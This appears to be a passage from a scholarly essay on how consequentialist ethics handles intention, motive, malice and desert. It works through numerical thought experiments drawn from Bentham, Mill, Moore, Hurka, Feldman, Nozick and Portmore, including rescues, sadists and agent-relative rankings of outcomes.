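Mill would not have said this. Eggleston (2017), in *Mill's Moral Standard*, takes the footnote as unambiguous evidence that Mill judged acts by their intended rather than actual consequences. Mill's better-known statement that actions are right as they "tend" to promote happiness is less clear on this point. Eggleston also cites Mill's example, taken from his father, of a doctor who gives a patient a drug that unexpectedly proves fatal. If acts are judged by their intended consequences, the doctor acted rightly and the tyrant wrongly, whatever happened afterwards.

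But the tyrant had a third option. He could have pulled the man out and let him go, which would have scored 100. Anyone advising him while the man was still in the water should have recommended this, so his best and worst plans both begin with the rescue. The rescue scores minus 185 only if we treat his later cruelty as more or less settled. A utilitarian who thinks the tyrant can still choose not to torture the man will say that he should rescue him and that only the torture is wrong. Mill's reply therefore works best if the tyrant has already made up his mind.

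Expected results are also a poor substitute for intention if we care about the difference between aiming at a harm and foreseeing it. A fisherman might pull the man out to collect the tyrant's bounty, knowing what the tyrant will do. The fisherman doesn't want anyone to suffer, and he would be just as happy if the tyrant paid him and then released the prisoner. His rescue still has an expected score of minus 185. Bentham would say that he intended the torture obliquely, and Sidgwick would hold him responsible for it, the thesis Anscombe attacked. If we judge by expected results, the tyrant's plan matters only as evidence of what will happen to the man, and the fisherman's knowledge of the plan is equally good evidence. Someone who accepts double effect will say that this test misses the difference between the tyrant, who aims at the torture, and the fisherman, who only foresees it.

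### What an intention predicts

Bentham thought that intentions matter after the harm is done as well as before. Besides the harm to the victim, he counted what he called "secondary mischief", which consists of the alarm that other people feel and the danger that they will suffer something similar. He explained in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* how this varies with the agent's state of mind:

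- A workman shoves a bricklayer, who falls off a house onto a passer-by. Nobody has any new reason to fear the bricklayer, so his fall has no secondary mischief.
- A groom gallops round a corner in a busy street and rides over somebody. People have some reason to fear him, and more reason the more careless he was.
- Someone hurts a person fully intending to, and without any mistake about the facts. Here the secondary mischief is at its highest.

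Bentham noticed that danger depends on the agent's real state of mind, while alarm depends on how that state of mind appears to others. A poisoner whose victim seems to have died of a fever creates considerable danger but no alarm.

Bentham thought a single act is evidence about the future because experience had confirmed two assumptions. The first is that things usually turn out as people intend. A butcher who means to knock down an ox usually does, though he may occasionally miss and hit a man. The second is that people who intend mischief once are likely to intend it again. Bentham therefore judged a person's disposition by the results that seemed likely to that person, even if the act was harmless. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, finds the first assumption plausible for short-term results but "wildly and implausibly optimistic" for long-term ones.

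Bentham thought we learn less about a person from a motive when we don't know what the person was prepared to do because of it. A father whose many children are starving steals a loaf and keeps none of it for himself. Another father, whose only child is hungry but in no danger of starving, sets fire to a house full of people to steal money for bread. Both act out of love for their children, but only the second seems likely to be a menace to his neighbours.

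Mill thought that Bentham had not taken this far enough. He argued in *Remarks on Bentham's Philosophy* (1833) that nobody can be a thief or a liar "without being much else". Judging a thief only by the harmful tendency of stealing would leave out everything else the theft reveals about the thief.

### What blame can change

Praise, blame and punishment are also acts with consequences, so a utilitarian can ask when they do any good. Bentham opposed punishing people for harm they neither meant nor expected, arguing that a threat cannot influence them. Ridge suspects that Mill would have endorsed this argument, but points out that such punishments might still deter other people, or persuade people to stay away from activities whose results they can't guarantee. A quarry owner who will have to pay for any injury, however unforeseeable, may decide not to use explosives near a road.

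Ridge uses punishment to explain why Mill tied morality to intention. Mill thought that calling an act wrong implies that the person ought to be punished for it, whether by the law, other people's opinion or their own conscience. If wrongness depends on when punishment is appropriate, and punishment usually works by changing what people intend to do, it makes sense to classify acts by intention. Roger Crisp had already suggested that Mill's remarks were advice on when to praise and blame people, not an attempt to state the standard of morality. Ridge mostly agrees, but thinks Mill saw the rules for blame as a moral standard too, derived from the principle of utility.

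On Ridge's account, judgments of acts and judgments of people have different purposes. We tell someone that an act was wrong to make them feel guilty and stop them from repeating it. We call someone a coward to make them ashamed of the motives that usually move them, in the hope that they will become a different sort of person. Because both judgments are meant to change behaviour, the distinction is natural for a utilitarian, but critics will notice that we can make either judgment without saying that cruelty *deserves* condemnation.

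G. E. Moore distinguished acts from agents more carefully in *Ethics* (1912). According to Sverdlik, Moore separated the question of whether an act is right from three others that people often confuse with it: whether the motive is good or bad in itself, whether motives of that kind generally produce right acts, and whether the agent deserves praise or blame. Moore argued that an act "deserves" blame if it would be right to blame it. Blaming someone is a separate act with its own results, so it can be right to blame someone for a right act. A utilitarian who judges by actual results can therefore say that the tyrant who died before the torture acted rightly and that we should still condemn him severely.

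### Good motives that lead to wrong acts

A person with excellent motives may also knowingly do what is not best. Adams studied this possibility by applying the test of utility directly to motives. On the theory he calls motive utilitarianism, one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it has more utility. The morally perfect person would have the most useful desires that humans can have, in the most useful strengths.

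His example is Jack, an art lover visiting Chartres cathedral for the first time. Jack planned to spend the morning there but is so excited that he stays all day, so he will miss dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and have trouble finding a bed. Late in the day he is looking at some carvings on the choir screen that he doesn't enjoy much and won't remember well. He knows that leaving now would be better on the whole, but he cares more about seeing everything.

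Suppose Jack gets 30 units of happiness from the cathedral and loses 8 by staying too long, for a total of 22. If he had been the kind of visitor who keeps checking whether each minute is worth it, he would have left on time but enjoyed the cathedral much less, for a total of 15. His enthusiasm is the better motive. But an act utilitarian, who judges each act by its own results, would still say his decision to stay at the choir screen was wrong, because by then he could have left and kept most of the 30 units his enthusiasm gave him.

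Adams also compares two women, Martha and Mary. Martha is obsessed with maximising utility. She realises that she and the people around her would be happier if she cared about particular things for their own sake, so she keeps trying to acquire such interests, but fails. Mary has always had them. A motive utilitarian has some reason to say that Mary has lived better than Martha, even though Martha always did the most useful thing she could.

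Derek Parfit called the wrong acts that come from such motives "blameless wrongdoing" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, Clare gives her child a benefit out of love when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. It would be worse if she didn't love her child, so Parfit's consequentialist says she acts wrongly but doesn't blame her. Unlike Alice, who could not have foreseen the bus crash, Clare knows she could do more good by helping the stranger.

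Adams worried about this strange kind of wrong. If people are better off not even trying to do what an act utilitarian says they ought to do, it is hard to believe that the "ought" expresses a serious moral obligation. He preferred a view he called "conscience utilitarianism", on which we have a duty to do something if and only if the most useful kind of conscience would demand it. Such a conscience would not trouble Jack about the choir screen, but would object to shoplifting even when the theft did very little harm. This view makes an ideally motivated person's state of mind part of the test for right action, which brings utilitarians somewhat closer to their critics.

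### When a motive changes what is right

Sverdlik argues that classical utilitarians were too quick to exclude motives from judgments of acts. They seem to have reasoned that a motive is a cause of an act, not a consequence, and is already in the past by the time someone acts. He replies that a motive guides an act while it is happening. Someone who kills for revenge, for example, may leave behind a wallet that someone who kills for money would take. People also care about motives for their own sake. If a classmate invites a girl to a dance, she wants to know whether he likes her or only wants to meet her popular friends.

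He gives a numerical example with two teenagers. One loves playing cards with her grandmother. The other dislikes the visits and goes only because she thinks it is her duty, and her grandmother can tell. In a table, he adds each grandchild's happiness to her grandmother's.

| | Visit | Stay away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grandchild who enjoys visiting | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Grandchild who visits from duty | −5 − 5 = −10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

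A utilitarian should say that the first grandchild acts rightly by visiting and the second acts wrongly. Sverdlik suggests the second should perhaps send an affectionate card instead. He concludes that motives can affect whether an act is right, although he thinks such cases are rare and arise mainly in close relationships.

We can't quite conclude from the numbers that the motive makes the difference. The second grandchild dislikes cards, which explains both why she needs a sense of duty to go and why the visit is miserable. If she went in the hope of an inheritance and sulked just as much, the totals would be the same. If she went from duty but hid her boredom, her grandmother might have a lovely afternoon. Sverdlik's other examples are better evidence, but there too the effects often depend on what people *believe* about a motive. If the boy at the dance conceals his reasons well enough,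 the girl will be just as happy as if he liked her.

Sverdlik also describes a way for motives to matter that doesn't depend on their effects. Choosing an act adds the act itself to the world as well as its results, so consequentialists should count any value that the act has in itself. Suppose that helping a neighbour produces 10 units of good and doing something else produces 12. A person who helps out of self-interest does the worse thing. But if acting from a love of what is right is worth 3 in itself, a person who helps for that reason produces 13, so helping is the better choice. Moore thought that some motives had value in themselves but denied that this could affect whether an act was right, and Sverdlik argues that he was mistaken. Hedonists can use this argument only by counting whatever pleasure or pain the motive itself contains.

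### Malice without further effects

Critics can accept everything utilitarians say about prediction and blame and still object that utilitarians condemn malice for the wrong reason. If malice is bad only because of what it causes, malice that causes nothing isn't bad at all.

A utilitarian would still forbid malicious harm. The attacker on the hiking trail acts wrongly even if he frightens nobody else and never strikes again, but his malice makes no difference to that verdict. To test the objection properly, we need cases in which only the malice could be wrong.

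If a tyrant pulls a man out of the sea in order to torture him, but dies before he can, his intention no longer predicts anything, because he can't hurt anybody again. Blame can't reform him either. A utilitarian might still condemn him to discourage other tyrants. That reason would disappear if nobody ever learned of his plan, but most people would still think there was something terrible about rescuing a man in order to torture him.

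A harder case for Bentham is a dying man who spends his last minutes alone, enjoying the thought of an old rival in agony. The rival is well and will never know. Bentham counts this pleasure as good while it lasts, so the daydream makes the world slightly better. This is a stronger objection than the critics' complaint that utilitarians would have to call such malice harmless.

Bentham's comparison of motives raises a problem for this reply even when intentions have all their usual effects. He thought that a harmful act does more secondary mischief if it comes from greed than if it comes from revenge, because the love of money influences people more constantly than anger does. On this view, a robber who breaks a hiker's leg for his wallet acts worse than an enemy who breaks it to watch him suffer. Many people would say the opposite. Bentham may have been wrong about the facts, and he made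 an exception for settled antipathy, which he thought was as constant as greed. But if new evidence about reoffending could reverse the ranking, the ranking isn't based on what most people find repellent about the enemy.

Utilitarians can reply that our reactions to such cases are unreliable. Malice nearly always does harm in real life, so we have learned to recoil from it, and we can't turn off that reaction just because a philosopher stipulates that the harm is absent. This is a reasonable answer to the daydream, which is unlike anything we normally judge. It is less convincing about the robber and the enemy, since both are familiar kinds of criminal and neither case relies on such a stipulation.

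Utilitarians could also judge kinds of motive instead of single instances. Adams notes that a general's bloodthirstiness may sometimes have better results than a kinder motive would, and that we still want to call it the worse motive. A utilitarian could agree by judging a motive by how useful it is on average. The daydream would then be bad because malice usually is. But Adams shows that such a test is hard to state, because the same desire might be described as a desire to protect Henry Franklin, one's spouse, the head of one's government or a man who has betrayed the public, and these kinds of desire have very different average effects. If we describe the dying man's motive as "malice that can't affect anyone", its average effect on other people is zero, and the daydream is harmless again. Even with a broader description, we would be condemning him for what malice does in other people's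 lives. Adams doubted that any purely utilitarian theory of the worth of motives is correct.

A consequentialist who wants to condemn the daydream for what it is can give up hedonism and count delight in another person's pain as bad in itself, as Moore did. On this view, the dying man makes the world worse even though his rival never finds out.

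## Whether the source of a pain or pleasure changes its value

Moore thought hedonists were most wrong about pleasures like the dying man's daydream. In "The Ideal", the last chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that cruelty is bad in itself and that the more a cruel person enjoys it, the worse it is. If he was right, a pleasure's value depends partly on what the pleasure is about. Most theories on which the daydream is bad leave open whether a pain's value depends on who or what caused it.

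### Moore's cruel minds and Smart's sadist

To find out what something is worth in itself, Moore imagined it existing alone. He pictured a universe containing only minds absorbed in cruelty, with no hope of ever thinking or feeling anything else, and judged it far worse than no universe at all. He denied that this judgment is only a reaction to the pain those minds enjoy, because things get worse if their delight increases while the amount of pain stays the same. He also found cruelty just as odious when the pain was imaginary. He thought it worse still if the cruel person knew that the pain was evil and, "strangely", also if he mistakenly thought it was good.

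Moore appealed to his principle of organic unities, which holds that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* explains that, for Moore, a sadist's pleasure keeps the value it would have by itself but belongs to a larger whole, pleasure at suffering, which is bad enough to outweigh it. Suppose that each unit of the sadist's delight is worth 1 as pleasure and makes the whole worse by 3. Five units then have a net value of 5 − 15 = −10, and ten units have a net value of −20. The badness of the whole has to grow with the delight, because if it stayed at −15, more delight would make the outcome better, which Moore denied.

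J. J. C. Smart reached the opposite conclusion in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams. He imagined a universe with a single conscious being, who falsely believes that others exist and are suffering terribly, and who delights in the thought. Smart preferred this universe to an empty one, and to one in which the same being grieves over the imagined suffering, because the sadist is happy and has nobody to harm.

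Smart admitted that the sadist is repugnant, but he attributed our reaction to the harm that sadists usually do. He compared it to the disgust we would feel at the taste of cheese if someone had given us an electric shock whenever we tasted it as children. He thought we would feel better disposed towards sadists if some odd law of psychology made their plots backfire and help people.

His explanation also accounts for Moore's observation about greater delight, since keener sadists usually do more harm. But someone could use the same argument against Smart's assumption that the sadist's happiness is worth something, since we may have learned to value happiness because it usually accompanies health and success. This wouldn't have troubled Smart much, because he believed that ultimate moral principles express attitudes. He also said he felt little urge to argue with anyone who disagreed about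 the sadist, because in practice everyone has plenty of other reasons to oppose sadism.

Smart was more worried about organic unities in general. W. D. Ross could say that breaking a promise is wrong even when it does some good, and Moore could reach the same verdict by saying that any whole containing a broken promise is bad. A utilitarian who can argue this way never has to disagree with Ross about what to do, so Smart concluded that the principle of organic unities destroys what is utilitarian in Moore's theory. Anyone who uses the principle to condemn cruel pleasures should be able to say which wholes are bad and why, though Smart's criticism doesn't show that those pleasures are good.

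Moore's account of cruelty also gives little support to the critic who thinks the attack on the hiking trail was worse than the rockfall, because the attacker felt hardly any pleasure. And if cruelty is equally odious when nobody is in pain, its badness lies in the cruel person's state of mind and doesn't make the hiker's pain any worse.

### Pleasures that don't count

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians have to count the pleasure people take in other people's subjection. Suppose 1,000 people each get 1 unit of enjoyment from keeping a minority family out of a public park, and the family loses 600 units. The ban then produces a net gain of 400 units. Utilitarians usually reply that real discrimination causes far more misery than this, enough to outweigh the enjoyment. But Rawls objected to counting the enjoyment at all. In his theory, people first agree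 on principles of justice, and someone who enjoys seeing others with less liberty has no claim to that enjoyment.

Rawls used principles of justice to decide which satisfactions count. A consequentialist who did the same would risk the circularity Frankena warned about, in which the right and the good each depend on the other.

The economist John Harsanyi tried to exclude such pleasures while remaining a utilitarian. He counted satisfied preferences instead of pleasures, and in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977) he left out antisocial preferences, such as those from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards a sadist doesn't require anyone to help him hurt people. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded.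 In the park example, this removes the 1,000 units, and the ban scores minus 600. The delight of Smart's deluded sadist scores 0, whereas Smart would give it a positive score and Moore a negative one.

Harsanyi can identify many antisocial preferences without moral words, because they are wishes that somebody else should be worse off. But this description also fits some preferences that most people would want to count. A sprinter who wants to win wants her rivals to lose, and the victim of a mugging may want to see the mugger punished. Counting the victim's resentment but not the mugger's malice, on the grounds that only the resentment is justified, uses a moral judgment to decide which preferences count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* warns that attempts to restrict preferences may become circular in this way.

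Harsanyi's rule also doesn't distinguish the two hikers. It excludes any satisfaction the attacker gets, but the hiker who is attacked and the one hit by a rock want equally to be free of pain.

### Hurka's account of loving good and evil

Thomas Hurka has developed Moore's idea into a set of rules. Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account*, gives a simplified version:

1. Pleasure is good.
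2. Pain is evil.
3. Pleasure about something good is good.
4. Pleasure about something evil is evil.
5. Pain about something good is evil.
6. Pain about something evil is good.

The account is recursive because the last four rules can apply to their own results. Suppose Ann enjoys a swim, and her enjoyment is good by rule 1. Her enjoyment pains Ben because he envies her, and his envy is evil by rule 5. Carla gloats over Ben's envious pain, and her gloating is evil by rule 4. Carla's gloating distresses Dan, and his distress is good by rule 6.

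These rules don't depend on anyone having acted rightly or wrongly, so Hurka avoids Frankena's circle. He can also partly answer Smart, since he has fixed rules for which attitudes are bad and can't invent a new organic unity whenever he dislikes the result of a calculation.

Hurka's full theory covers desires and actions as well as feelings, since *Value Theory* describes virtue as desiring, pursuing and taking pleasure in good things for their own sake. An attacker who tries to hurt a hiker just for the sake of hurting him therefore loves evil, even if he feels nothing at the time. A robber who breaks the hiker's leg to get his wallet doesn't love evil in this sense. Hurka thinks we should care about things in proportion to their value, so he can still criticise the robber for caring more about a wallet than about somebody's leg. But a driver who risks other people's lives to arrive five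 minutes early has the same fault. Unlike the doctrine of double effect, Hurka's theory therefore doesn't distinguish harm inflicted as a means from harm accepted as a side effect.

Hurka also argues that the value of a virtuous attitude is always smaller in size than the value, good or bad, of the thing it is about. If someone's pain scores minus 10, another person's compassion for it must be worth less than 10, because otherwise a world with the pain and the compassion would be at least as good as a world with neither. If this limit, which Hurka states for virtue, also applies to vice, the malice behind the attack on the hiker is less bad than the pain, and the whole event scores between minus 10 and minus 20.

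Under these rules, a sadist's pleasure is good because it is pleasure and evil because it is pleasure in pain. Many people would prefer to say that it isn't good at all, a position Hurka calls the "conditionality view". He argued that this view is circular. To know whether Carla's gloating is good under rule 1, we would first have to know whether Ben's envy is evil. To know that, we would have to know whether Ann's pleasure is good, which takes us back to rule 1.

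Hiller avoids the circle by restricting the first two rules so that they don't apply to pleasures and pains about other pleasures and pains. Ann's enjoyment of her swim still falls under rule 1, but only rule 4 applies to Carla's gloating, so the gloating is simply evil.

The change creates a problem about compassion. If only rule 6 applies to compassionate pain, that pain is simply good, and we would have a reason to tell our friends all our troubles so that they could suffer with us. Hurka points out that people sometimes hide bad news to spare their friends. Hiller suggests that someone who agrees with Hurka here could say that all pain is evil and drop rules 5 and 6. But then compassion has no value in itself, and envy is no worse than an equally painful headache. Hurka's double scoring, though it looks odd, explains why we admire compassionate friends and also try not to upset them.

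### Feldman's adjustment for desert

Another view is that the value of a pain or pleasure depends partly on whether the person deserves it. Moore argued that adding some pain to a vicious state of mind can make the whole better, and he used this to defend retributive punishment. Older utilitarians usually explained desert by the effects of reward and punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desert quotes Sidgwick's description of this approach, on which people deserve a reward if rewarding them will encourage useful services. The entry offers the counterexample of a popular man who has done something bad, though nobody believes he did it. Punishing him would only cause outrage, but he still deserves it.

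Feldman (1997), in *Adjusting utility for justice*, makes desert part of the value of an outcome. He imagines a world of cruel Haves, who live on stolen goods, and decent Have Nots, who rightfully own those goods and have never enjoyed anything. Someone has extra goods to hand out, which will produce the same amount of pleasure whoever gets them. Most people would give them to the Have Nots because they deserve them more, which is a better reason than sparing them another disappointment.

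According to Arrhenius, in *Desert as Fit*, Feldman held that pleasures are better and pains worse when the person deserves pleasure, and that both matter less when the person deserves pain. But Feldman's figures don't follow this rule. He gave a life with 1 unit of pleasure a value of 2 if the person deserved exactly that much, and a value of minus 49 if the person deserved 100 units. By his rule, the pleasure of the person who deserves more should be more valuable. In *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* (1997), Ingmar Persson distinguishes two ideas that Feldman conflates: that the pleasures of deserving people are worth more, and that it is good for people to get what they deserve. Persson rejects both, as well as a combination of them.

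Arrhenius tries to rescue the idea about fit by counting the value of a life as the pleasure in it plus a separate value for how closely that pleasure matches what the person deserves. Suppose a life loses half a point for every unit by which its pleasure differs from what the person deserves. A Have already has 10 units of pleasure and deserves none, while a Have Not has none and deserves 10. The new goods will give one of them 10 more units, and we can ignore any disappointment.

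| Who gets the goods | Value of the Have's life | Value of the Have Not's life | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Have | 20 − 10 = 10 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |
| The Have Not | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 15 |

A hedonist would count 20 units of pleasure either way. The adjustment for desert makes helping the Have Not better by 10, without any rule against helping thieves.

Keeping the two values separate also helps answer an objection from Hurka. On Feldman's original view, deserved pain is simply good, so we ought to be purely pleased when a court punishes a criminal. Hurka thinks the right reaction is more sombre, because the pain is still bad as pain even if justice requires it.

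*Justicized consequentialism* makes the more basic objection that theories like Feldman's aren't fully consequentialist, because they can't explain the value of justice without relying on ideas about right and wrong. How strong this objection is depends on what makes people deserving. Feldman's list includes how much pleasure people have already had, how hard they have tried, how morally worthy they are and what rights they have. We can measure past pleasure without knowing who acted wrongly. But the Haves deserve less partly because they stole, and a consequentialist who makes that claim has to explain, without appealing to desert, why stealing was wrong.

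Desert doesn't distinguish the two hikers either. If neither did anything to deserve a broken leg, their injuries are equally undeserved. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* argues that when a criminal escapes punishment but suffers as much as he deserves in a car accident, his suffering is as good in itself as if a court had imposed it. On this view, the value of a pain depends on what the sufferer deserves, and it makes no difference whether a person or a rock inflicted it.

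### When an intended injury hurts more

A hedonist can agree that real attacks are usually worse than accidents. Victims may feel humiliated or betrayed, as well as afraid afterwards, and in some experiments people report more pain when they think someone is hurting them on purpose. The hedonist adds this extra suffering to the total without giving the attacker's intention any value of its own.

The two explanations can give different values when the victim is mistaken about what happened. Suppose a broken leg scores minus 10, the humiliation of believing it was an attack takes off 2, and a non-hedonist takes off another 2 for real malice. If the attacker pushes a boulder from above so that the hiker thinks it fell by itself, the hiker isn't humiliated, so a hedonist scores the injury at minus 10 and the non-hedonist scores it at minus 12.

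| What happens | Hedonist's score | Score if malice is bad in itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rock falls, and the hiker knows it | −10 | −10 |
| The rock falls, but the hiker thinks someone pushed it | −12 | −12 |
| Someone pushes the rock, but the hiker thinks it fell | −10 | −12 |
| Someone pushes the rock, and the hiker knows it | −12 | −14 |

The theories differ only on the two cases in which someone pushes the rock. People who say that attacks are worse because they leave deeper scars agree with the hedonist, even if they consider themselves critics. To disagree, they have to say that the disguised attack is worse than the rockfall even though the hiker will never notice any difference.

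### Saving one person from murder or several from accidents

If the intention behind a harm makes the outcome worse, that intention should affect whom we rescue. Suppose a coastguard with one helicopter can either stop a murder on an island or save some swimmers swept out to sea. All the deaths would be painless, all the victims have equally good lives ahead of them, and their families would grieve equally and never learn how they died. The murderer will never kill again. Let an accidental death score minus 100, and let a murder be k times as bad.

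Stopping the murder prevents a loss of 100k, and saving n swimmers prevents a loss of 100n. The coastguard should therefore stop the murder whenever n is less than k.

| Number of swimmers | k = 1.5 | k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | stop the murder (150 against 100) | stop the murder (300 against 100) |
| 2 | save the swimmers (150 against 200) | stop the murder (300 against 200) |
| 3 | save the swimmers (150 against 300) | either (300 against 300) |
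| 4 | save the swimmers (150 against 400) | save the swimmers (300 against 400) |

When k is 3, the coastguard lets two swimmers drown to save one person on the island from murder, which is hard to accept. The swimmers could object that the person on the island has no more to lose than either of them. The extra badness of the murder isn't a loss to that person, who would lose just as much by dying in an accident.

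A k of 1.5 only breaks a tie when the choice is between one murder victim and one accident victim, but it matters more when the numbers are larger or a rescue might fail. The coastguard should save ten people from a massacre (1,500) before fourteen from a shipwreck (1,400), although four more people die. It should also abandon a swimmer who is certain to survive if the helicopter comes (100) for a 70 per cent chance of stopping a murder (105). With k at 3, a 34 per cent chance would be enough.

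Bentham and Smart would set k at 1, because the case excludes all the further effects that normally make murder worse. Hurka could accept 1.5 but not 3. If the malice must be less bad than the death it aims at, k has to be below 2, and the coastguard would never save one person from murder rather than two from drowning. Hurka's theory may support an even lower k, since the malice exists as soon as the murderer decides to kill. A coastguard who knocks the gun out of his hand saves the victim and prevents the murderer's satisfaction, but can't undo the malice. Most of the extra 50 points would be lost whatever the coastguard did.

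*Consequentialism* describes a version of the theory that gives preventing rights violations priority over preventing any other loss, however large. No finite k would be high enough for this version, so the coastguard would have to stop one murder and let a thousand swimmers drown. In *Value Theory*, Hurka calls such claims dubious in general, because whatever makes something valuable at all seems to make it valuable enough to outweigh other things sometimes.

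Kieran Setiya, by contrast, argues in "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018) that an ordinary killing is roughly as bad as an accidental death, so the coastguard should save the larger number. He thinks a more specific kind of killing is much worse, such as killing one person as a means of saving several others. This fits most people's reactions to rescues, but it has the strange result that acts which each kill one person, perhaps in exactly the same way, get very different scores. If an ordinary killing scores minus 1, killing one person to prevent five ordinary killings must score below minus 5, or it would be worth doing. Killing one person to stop five other people from each doing *that* must then score below minus 25, and the next step must score below minus 125.

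Setiya needs these scores because no single value of k can explain both whom we should rescue and whom we may kill. Suppose a surgeon could secretly kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five people who will otherwise die of natural causes. Most people think this would be wrong. For the killing to outweigh the five deaths, k must be more than 5, but then the coastguard should stop one murder before saving five swimmers. If k is 1.5 or even 3, the surgeon should kill the patient. Malice can't be what makes the killing worse than the five deaths, because the surgeon may feel only sorrow for the patient and concern for the other five.

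Raising k also doesn't forbid committing one murder to prevent more. Someone who could stop two murders by committing one would compare a loss of 100k with a loss of 200k, and would commit the murder whatever k was. A consequentialist who wants to forbid this, but still let the coastguard save the larger number, could give a killing more weight in the ranking of the person who would commit it than in anyone else's.

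## The reply that agents may rank outcomes from their own position

People who share one ranking of outcomes will have to commit one murder to prevent two, however bad an outcome murder is. The American philosopher Robert Nozick described this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he imagined a "utilitarianism of rights" whose followers would try to minimise violations of rights, just as ordinary utilitarians try to maximise happiness.

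Course notes from Pomona College on Nozick's argument use the example of a sheriff who can prevent a riot by executing an innocent man. If he refuses, ten innocent people will die. If the rioters would murder all ten, a sheriff who only wanted as few murders as possible would carry out the execution. Nozick thought we don't treat rights as goals in this way. He called them "side constraints", limits on what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of having fewer rights violated.

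### Why a single ranking can't produce the ban

In *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, Schroeder (2007) explains why consequentialists can't derive a ban on murdering to prevent more murders from any ranking of outcomes that everyone shares. Suppose Franz can stop Hans and Jens from committing one murder each, but only by murdering somebody himself. Most people think he shouldn't. A consequentialist could agree by claiming that a murder by Franz is worse than the other two combined. But then Hans ought to commit a murder if that would stop Franz, and there is nothing special about Franz, whose name Schroeder "pulled out of a hat".

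The ban has to protect people from all three men. If F, H and J stand for the badness of a murder by Franz, Hans and Jens, a shared ranking would have to satisfy three conditions:

- F > H + J
- H > F + J
- J > F + H

Adding the first two inequalities gives F + H > F + H + 2J, which is true only if J is negative. A murder by Jens would then be good, so a shared ranking cannot work.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed in the early 1980s that the value of a state of affairs can depend on the evaluator's part in it. He asked why the situation in *Othello* should have the same moral value from the position of Othello, who killed Desdemona, as from that of someone who wasn't involved. If each person has a separate ranking, the contradiction disappears, because no single ranking has to satisfy all three conditions. The first holds in Franz's ranking, the second in Hans's and the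 third in Jens's.

Douglas Portmore and others have built a full moral theory on this idea. They judge acts by the following rule, in which O(x) is the outcome of act x and >ₐ means "ranks higher relative to agent a":

x is permissible for a if and only if a has no available alternative y such that O(y) >ₐ O(x).

Portmore adds in *Consequentialism* that the ranking must be what ultimately makes the act permissible. In the traditional version, it makes no difference whose ranking is used, because everybody has the same one. The outcome of an act here includes everything that would be the case if the agent performed it, so it includes the act itself and the agent's reasons for it.

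Suppose each person scores a murder they commit at minus 300 and a murder anyone else commits at minus 100.

| Outcome | Franz's ranking | A bystander's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Franz commits one murder, and Hans and Jens commit none | −300 (worse) | −100 (better) |
| Franz commits none, and Hans and Jens commit one each | −200 (better) | −200 (worse) |

The rule forbids Franz to commit the murder, and would also forbid Hans or Jens to commit one in his place. With these scores, Franz would still have to murder somebody to prevent four other murders. Portmore describes a version that gives 500 times the weight to harm people do by breaking such a ban, which would forbid a murder even to prevent hundreds of others. A theorist who wants an absolute ban can rank every outcome in which Franz murders someone below every outcome in which he doesn't.

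Portmore lets the two rankings differ because agents can have special responsibilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer to keep his word even though Bert and Carl will then break theirs.

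The bystander's column is harder to accept. On this view, she should hope Franz commits a murder he is forbidden to commit, and she should leave a door unlocked even if locking it would stop him. Portmore's supporters can point out that people sometimes should hope someone else will act wrongly. If Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, a mother whose child is in the smaller group should want him to save that group, even if he ought to save the larger one. But the mother's hope comes from love for her child, whereas the bystander has no tie to anyone involved and would be standing by while Franz murders someone.

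A further question is whether a ban on murder forbids a person to commit one murder now to prevent himself from committing more later. In *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, Hammerton (2017) imagines a man called Raskolnikov, who knows that he will soon give in to homicidal urges and kill several people unless he commits a single murder now. If he will otherwise kill three, his ranking gives minus 300 for one murder now and minus 900 for three later, so by that ranking he should commit the murder now. To forbid this, a theorist can give each person a separate ranking for each moment, in which a murder he commits at that moment counts most.

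Hammerton shows that this can't be right for every duty. Natasha sets up a scheme to defraud four pensioners and then repents. She can stop either the first fraud now or the other three later, and she clearly ought to stop the three. Perhaps the cases differ because Natasha is only choosing which of her victims to rescue, whereas Raskolnikov would have to kill somebody.

### How to write intention into the ranking

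To consequentialize a rival moral theory is to restate it as a form of consequentialism by changing how outcomes are ranked. Whatever makes an act wrong in the rival theory becomes something that makes an outcome rank lower. On the intention-centred view, an act is wrong because the agent aims at harm, so in the restated version each agent must rank an outcome lower if it includes harm that he or she intended.

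The tactical and terror bombers each kill 200 civilians and shorten the war by a month, which we can suppose saves 1,000 lives. Each pilot counts 1 for a life saved, minus 1 for a death he only foresees and minus 10 for a death he intends. Staying on the ground scores 0.

- Tactical bomber: 1,000 − 200 = 800, so he may fly.
- Terror bomber: 1,000 − (10 × 200) = −1,000, so he may not.

These are the verdicts of someone who accepts double effect. With a weight of 10, terror bombing becomes permissible if it saves more than 2,000 lives, as in the weaker, secular versions of the principle. A Catholic who thinks the ban is absolute can put all outcomes in which the pilot intentionally kills innocent people at the bottom of his ranking. The words "that I intended" are essential, because if the pilot gave everyone's intended killings the same weight, he would have to fly one terror raid to prevent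 two others of the same size. The ranking also avoids the circle Frankena warned about, because it refers only to what the pilot intends.

Some moral theories are harder to restate. The philosopher Campbell Brown argues that consequentialists can't allow for dilemmas in which every available act is wrong, because a ranking normally has at least one outcome that nothing else outranks. One proposed solution is a circular ranking, in which outcome A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A. Anscombe's absolute bans don't raise this difficulty, since she thought people could always obey them.

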